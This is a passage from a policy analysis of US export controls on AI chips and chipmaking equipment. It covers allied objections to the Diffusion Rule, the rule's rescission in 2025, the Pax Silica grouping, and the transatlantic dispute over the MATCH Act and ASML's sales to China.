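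- On 15 January, a deputy foreign minister expressed regret to the U.S. ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, who promised further consultations.
- On 16 January, officials from three Polish ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and asked for a change in Poland's favour. The American side suggested that a review was possible but gave no details.

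State Department diplomats were answering complaints about a Commerce Department rule that they could not explain or change. On the day of the meeting with Center, Virkkunen told Standerski that she had called Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to demand first-tier treatment for every EU member.

The two governments also disagreed about consultation. The White House said it had developed the rule during ten months of engagement that included "foreign allies and partners". Poland's digital ministry told the national news agency, PAP, that nobody had ever consulted it (*Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*, 2025). Both statements could be true if Washington spoke mainly to the governments it planned to exempt, or to other Polish ministries.

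Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also brought up the chip limits with Vice President JD Vance at an AI summit in Paris in February. Standerski called the talks with Trump's officials "very constructive" and thought Poland had a good chance of promotion, according to a Froggyweb news report.

### Lobbying and quieter diplomacy

After raising questions publicly, Switzerland turned to paid lobbying. Its economic affairs secretariat confirmed that it had hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help the country gain full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips* put the cost at half a million francs. The contract became public because American law required the firm to report it.

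Portugal's government said almost nothing in public. Two ministries did not comment for ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases*, but an unnamed source said the government had presented its arguments to the Americans. The outlet attributed Portugal's ranking to its closeness to China, including Chinese stakes in major Portuguese companies. The U.S. embassy in Lisbon, which is part of the State Department, would not discuss the reasons. It encouraged Portugal to use the public comment period and referred further questions to the Commerce Department.

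The limit would have had little immediate effect on Portugal, where the national supercomputer, Deucalion, had about 130 graphics chips. The government had more reason to worry about future investment. The European Commission planned to support AI "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, twice Portugal's basic allocation. In *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (ECO News, 2025), a Commission source said that access to chips was a relevant practical consideration, though not a bar to applying. The article also reports that the property company Merlin moved 72 megawatts of planned data-centre capacity out of Portugal and added 78 in Madrid. ECO News attributes the move to the American rule, but the chief executive's quoted remarks give no reason for it.

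An Israeli parliamentary committee held an emergency meeting about the limits, according to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*. Israeli finance ministry officials were holding talks on the arrangements in February, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* (2025). Saudi Arabia was better placed to bargain, and was negotiating directly over a trade agreement and AI chip supplies when President Trump visited in May.

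### The rescission of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) first cited harm to innovation and heavy paperwork, as American companies had. It then adopted the allies' complaint, stating that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Allied protests may have contributed to the decision, but Microsoft and other technology companies had been lobbying for the same outcome.

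Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, ordered enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to formalise the rescission in a regulation and issue a replacement rule later. The same day, it issued guidance on how companies could keep chips from being diverted and warned them about letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models.

Guidance was weaker than the rule BIS had dropped because it did not require a licence for each large sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rescission ended proposed controls on Chinese access to computing centres in third countries. Some members of Congress were already criticising Nvidia for failing to stop Chinese buyers from getting around the controls through other markets. The diplomatic objection to the tiers was strong, but removing them did nothing to solve this problem.

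BIS was slow to change the regulations. In January 2026 the law firm Willkie noted in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the rule's formal amendments were still in place, including what appeared to be a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS loosened its policy on sales of the Nvidia H200 to China that month, it amended a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still referred to limits for each country. This suggests that BIS had not completed the repeal more than fifteen months after announcing it. Exporters were relying on an instruction not to enforce the rule, which is easier to reverse than a repeal.

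Bilateral deals replaced parts of the rule. In August 2025, the EU agreed to a trade deal that included $40 billion of American AI chips. In *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, Bermingham (2025) reports that the deal also included security standards to prevent "technology leakage to destinations of concern". This commitment to prevent diversion covered the whole EU, without dividing its members into tiers.

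Deals favoured governments that could get Washington's attention. Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, praised the rescission, according to Israel National News. But a senior source told Globes that the Americans were preoccupied with China and not very open to talks with Israel (*US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*). Another source said the U.S. Trade Representative was mainly handling the negotiations over chips and tariffs, so State again did not have the lead role.

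### Pax Silica and the State Department's new role

The Trump administration gave State a larger role in promoting American AI than it had in restricting chips. Under a programme to export American AI systems, the Secretary of State chairs the group that coordinates loans, guarantees and other government finance for foreign sales, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a grouping to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it.

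Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia joined before the Netherlands, which attended the launch but did not sign. The Dutch government said it was waiting to move with its European partners. Its foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June 2026, and the European Commission joined the same day, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

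The Dutch did not treat membership in Pax Silica as a promise to follow American export controls. Sjoerdsma had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, and in July his government still insisted on deciding its own policy. By joining, the government hoped to show Congress it was already a reliable partner. Pax Silica appears to work through political commitment and access to shared investment, and to leave export licensing decisions to national governments.

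Distrust also grew that summer over access to AI models. On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreigners from two of the most advanced models made by the American company Anthropic, which then suspended both worldwide. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", almost the same words she had used about chips in January 2025, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The administration lifted the ban within weeks, but on 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable with arguments against the idea that Washington held a "kill switch" over American technology. In a Reuters report on the cable, carried by The Jerusalem Post, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said the Americans had given no sign "that they are reliable partners".

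The State Department was meanwhile trying to make a broad group of friendly governments more exclusive. In June 2026, 35 countries signed an American-backed "AI Opportunity Statement". The following month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, open to any country. Reuters then reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell the 35 signatories they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. Officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", as quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. They also described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "a commitment" and not just a membership.

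The State Department had not sent the letter when The Next Web described it, and declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft is evidence of what American officials were considering, and the final wording could have been softer. It threatened exclusion from investment opportunities reserved for Pax Silica's members, which by then numbered roughly two dozen. Only Kazakhstan belonged to both the American and Chinese groupings, so the letter would have served mainly as a warning to countries that had not yet joined China's.

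## Should Washington persuade its allies or compel them?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, warned Congress about backfilling, in which foreign suppliers sell China the equipment that American firms are not allowed to sell. In April 2026 members of Congress proposed two remedies. One congressman asked the State Department to press the Dutch government over a single ASML machine. A bipartisan group backed the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American controls and apply American rules to the companies of allies that missed it.

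### The dispute over ASML's NXT:1965i

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 20 April 2026 that ASML planned to start shipping the NXT:1965i, an immersion DUV machine, to China as early as the fourth quarter. He said the recipients would include factories that support Huawei's AI chips. The committee published his request in *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

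The gap Moolenaar alleged evidently concerns overlay, or alignment accuracy, since he asked BIS to drop the upper overlay limit from one of its own rules. The Dutch licence requirement stops at an overlay error of 2.40 nanometres, so a less accurate immersion machine needs no licence. Moolenaar argued that the limits covered only machines already on the market, and that ASML was reviving a discontinued model to get around them. He did not give that model's overlay error.

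His evidence was uneven. ASML markets a model with almost the same name, the NXT:1965Ci, for volume production at generations below 20 nanometres. That supports his claim that the machine can make advanced chips, though a factory could also use it for ordinary ones. His evidence for the shipment plan was a news item about an analyst's forecast.

Moolenaar wanted State to engage the Dutch immediately. He said they should at least treat the NXT:1965i as strictly as the more capable NXT:1980i when the buyer was a Chinese chip factory. In case they refused, he wanted State and Commerce to have a "unilateral backstop" ready, in which BIS would remove its overlay limit and, if necessary, use the foreign direct product rule to require American licences for shipments from the Netherlands to advanced Chinese factories. He asked State for a briefing by 4 May. The public record does not show whether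 State gave one, whether it raised the machine with The Hague, or how ASML and the Dutch government answered him.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act would turn Moolenaar's sequence of diplomacy first and compulsion second into law, for many more machines. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, set out a detailed version on 16 June 2026, when he offered the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. If Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, had his text enacted on 31 December 2026, for example, the timetable would be:

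- **From the first day,** the head of BIS and the Secretary of State would ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
- **By 31 March 2027 (day 90),** the same two officials would identify the machines and Chinese factories that warrant controls, in consultation with allies.
- **By 30 April (day 120),** they would report to Congress on the negotiations and on any further incentives that allies needed.
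- **By 28 August (day 240),** they would either certify that every supplier country had matching controls or give Congress a list of those that did not.
- **After that,** Commerce would have to apply American controls to equipment from the listed countries. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

The bill has separate controls for machines and for factories. The machine controls apply to "chokepoint" machines and components, meaning those that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at comparable quality. Governments would by default refuse to license sales of these anywhere in China. The bill lists some machines from the start, including immersion lithography machines regardless of overlay error, so it would cover the NXT:1965i.

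The second set restricts nearly everything that key factories buy, including ordinary equipment. It covers plants in China that make advanced chips, plants of certain Chinese chipmakers already under American controls, and Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. The bill exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate, unless they belong to one of the last two groups.

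Servicing would need a licence too. Baumgartner's definition includes remote help, software updates, training and troubleshooting, so ASML could not avoid the rule by keeping its engineers in the Netherlands. The text does not ban servicing, although news accounts describe it as a ban. Governments would be expected to review servicing applications under "the same standard" as sales, which probably means a presumption of refusal.

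The penalty relies on a broad version of the foreign direct product rule. Commerce could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine if it contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumed to come from American technology or tools. It could also restrict how foreign companies use essential American components. If the Dutch had not acted by September 2027 and ASML wanted to sell an NXT:1965i to an advanced SMIC plant, ASML might need no Dutch licence, but Commerce would have to prohibit the sale. If the Dutch later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to restore them if the Dutch weakened theirs.

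The State Department would gain a larger formal role in making chip rules. BIS now leads the drafting, and State is one of several departments that review the text. The Secretary of State would share responsibility for choosing the targets, negotiating with allies and certifying the results. But Commerce would impose the controls, and State's diplomats could offer an ally little more than extra time and a choice of legal method, as long as its controls had "the same practical effect" as American ones.

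### Three versions and an unfinished vote

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the bill on 2 April. The table compares their summary in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) with the House committee text in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) and with the June amendment.

| | Senators' summary, 2 April | House committee text, 20 April | House amendment, 16 June |
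|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Chinese companies | All chip factories of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC | Advanced chip factories, certain chipmakers already under controls, and equipment makers | Same as 20 April |
| Machines | Tools China cannot make, such as immersion DUV | A minimum list, plus anything the United States or an ally already presumes it will refuse | The minimum list, plus whatever the review adds |
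| Extra time | A waiver of unstated length | Up to 60 days, if State, Defense and Energy concur | Up to 60 days, in coordination with those departments |

The June text gives allies somewhat more room. It requires American officials to consult them in the review and lets those officials keep their certifications confidential. Confidentiality could help governments that fear Chinese retaliation, because they could tighten their licensing without announcing it.

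The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December members of Congress were still trying to add the MATCH Act to the final defence bill before the holiday recess. 葉 (2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*) gives the deadline for allies as 150 days, so the longer House deadline may not survive. Congress was due to vote later in December (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

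### The case for compulsion

Supporters of compelling allies first argue that the current rules are unequal. Ricketts said that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". The complaint has a factual basis, since American engineers need a licence to help advanced Chinese factories to which Dutch and Japanese companies can send engineers.

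However, the same rules would cost some countries' companies more than others'. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so a ban on selling them to China would fall on ASML and its one Japanese rival, Nikon. Supporters can answer that American makers of etching and deposition tools have borne similar losses since 2022. But the bill also forbids Commerce to use the waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, which gives Europeans a reason to suspect a commercial motive.

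A common deadline would also make it easier for each ally to act. Chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Ricketts's office quotes in support of the bill. If either country stopped selling a type of machine on its own, a company in the other could take the orders, so neither government has much reason to go first. Under the MATCH Act, each government would know that the other's companies faced the same restriction.

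Voluntary coordination could achieve the same thing if the allies agreed to move together. They partly did in 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect within six weeks of each other. But three years later the two governments still had not matched the American controls on services or on named Chinese chipmakers. Supporters of compulsion can reasonably doubt that more talks without a deadline would close those gaps.

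### The case against

The Dutch government objects first to who makes the decision. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, said in December, as quoted by Darroch. The bill's supporters reply that it begins with negotiation and lets each ally write its own rules. That choice is limited, because Washington would block the sale of a machine even if the ally considered it safe to sell.

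The cost to ASML could be large, but estimates vary. China accounts for about 20 percent of the company's sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026), Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. JP Morgan forecast a smaller loss, cutting its estimate of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese sales of the company's less advanced machines to dry up. If China's share of sales would otherwise have stayed at 20 percent, that cut equals about half of ASML's Chinese business. Supporters of the bill would accept that loss to keep the machines from Chinese chipmakers.

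Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML, warned that the measures could disrupt global chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The exemption for existing foreign-owned plants in China reduces this risk. But Chinese-owned plants would still need licensed servicing for any immersion machines they used, even if they made only ordinary chips. If governments refused those licences, the machines would gradually become less reliable, and the plants' foreign customers would suffer too.

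ASML also argues that the bill would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Dutch members of parliament also warned Congress in a letter that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

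Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects the opposite. He said China could not make its own chips without these tools and that this would probably remain true "for years to come". The bill also tries to slow Chinese toolmakers by cutting off the foreign lasers, optics and other parts they use. Both sides could be right, since a ban could hold back Chinese chip production for several years while giving Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy and improve domestic machines. The bill would expire after five years, so its value depends heavily on how quickly those machines improve.

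### Europe's campaign and Japan's quieter position

Dutch ministers were already lobbying in Washington in June. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the visit, which included Sjoerdsma, as the second by cabinet members in a short period. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica during that trip, but the bill continued to advance.

The campaign grew much louder in November. The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026) and called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far".

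Four days later the Dutch took the dispute to a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported them, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that he also called the EU's existing controls effective and said there was "no leakage". These assurances do not answer the American complaint, which is mainly about sales that European rules allow.

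Several ministers raised the bill with the U.S. Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. A senior European official said the White House described the bill as Congress's initiative, according to 葉. This left the Europeans without a clear negotiating partner in the executive branch. The accounts of the meeting do not mention the State Department.

Brussels was also weighing retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The threat of a trade dispute gives Congress a reason to hesitate. Retaliating would be costly for the EU, so the threat may be most useful before Congress votes.

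On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" during a visit to Paris. He planned to discuss it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Beside him, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state came under economic pressure. Two days later Jetten announced that the cabinet would write to Congress, as parliament had done, according to *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

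Japan's position is harder to establish. 葉 says Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure as ASML, but the accounts of the European campaign do not quote a Japanese minister. Japan would have less to change on lithography, because its rule already requires a licence for immersion machines regardless of overlay, but more to change on servicing and on ordinary equipment for advanced factories. Tokyo may also prefer to negotiate privately, as it largely did in 2023.

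### Do Nvidia's sales to China weaken the request?

In his letter to Rubio, Moolenaar called the ASML machine "another H20 moment". Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to fall just below the American limits. The comparison supports his argument about loopholes, but it also shows that an American company had already done what he accused ASML of doing.

American policy has since become more permissive. In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell China the more powerful Nvidia H200. Approval is not guaranteed, and the policy alone does not show how many chips have reached Chinese buyers. But a Dutch official could fairly ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines, on the grounds that they help China make AI chips, when Nvidia may apply to sell China better chips directly.

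American officials can argue that it is consistent to sell China chips but withhold lithography machines, especially if the goal is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. A shipment of chips gives China a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make new chips for many years. The United States also restricts its own equipment makers more tightly than the Dutch restrict ASML, so it is not asking ASML to accept limits from which it exempts American companies.

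The Nvidia policy therefore weakens the claim that allies must make sacrifices for an urgent security need, but it does little to weaken the argument for equal rules on equipment. The policy is also unlikely to be the main obstacle to agreement. Sjoerdsma and Šefčovič based their public objections on sovereignty and the lack of consent, and those objections would still apply if Washington stopped every H200 sale.

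The State Department helps review these applications, but they are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it supported or opposed a particular sale. It could therefore end up asking the Dutch government for restraint while taking part in decisions to approve Nvidia's exports.

Sjoerdsma said in November that talks with the United States were making good progress. The Dutch task then became harder. According to Darroch, there were new calls in Washington to keep chip technology from China just as the Dutch were asking Congress to spare ASML.
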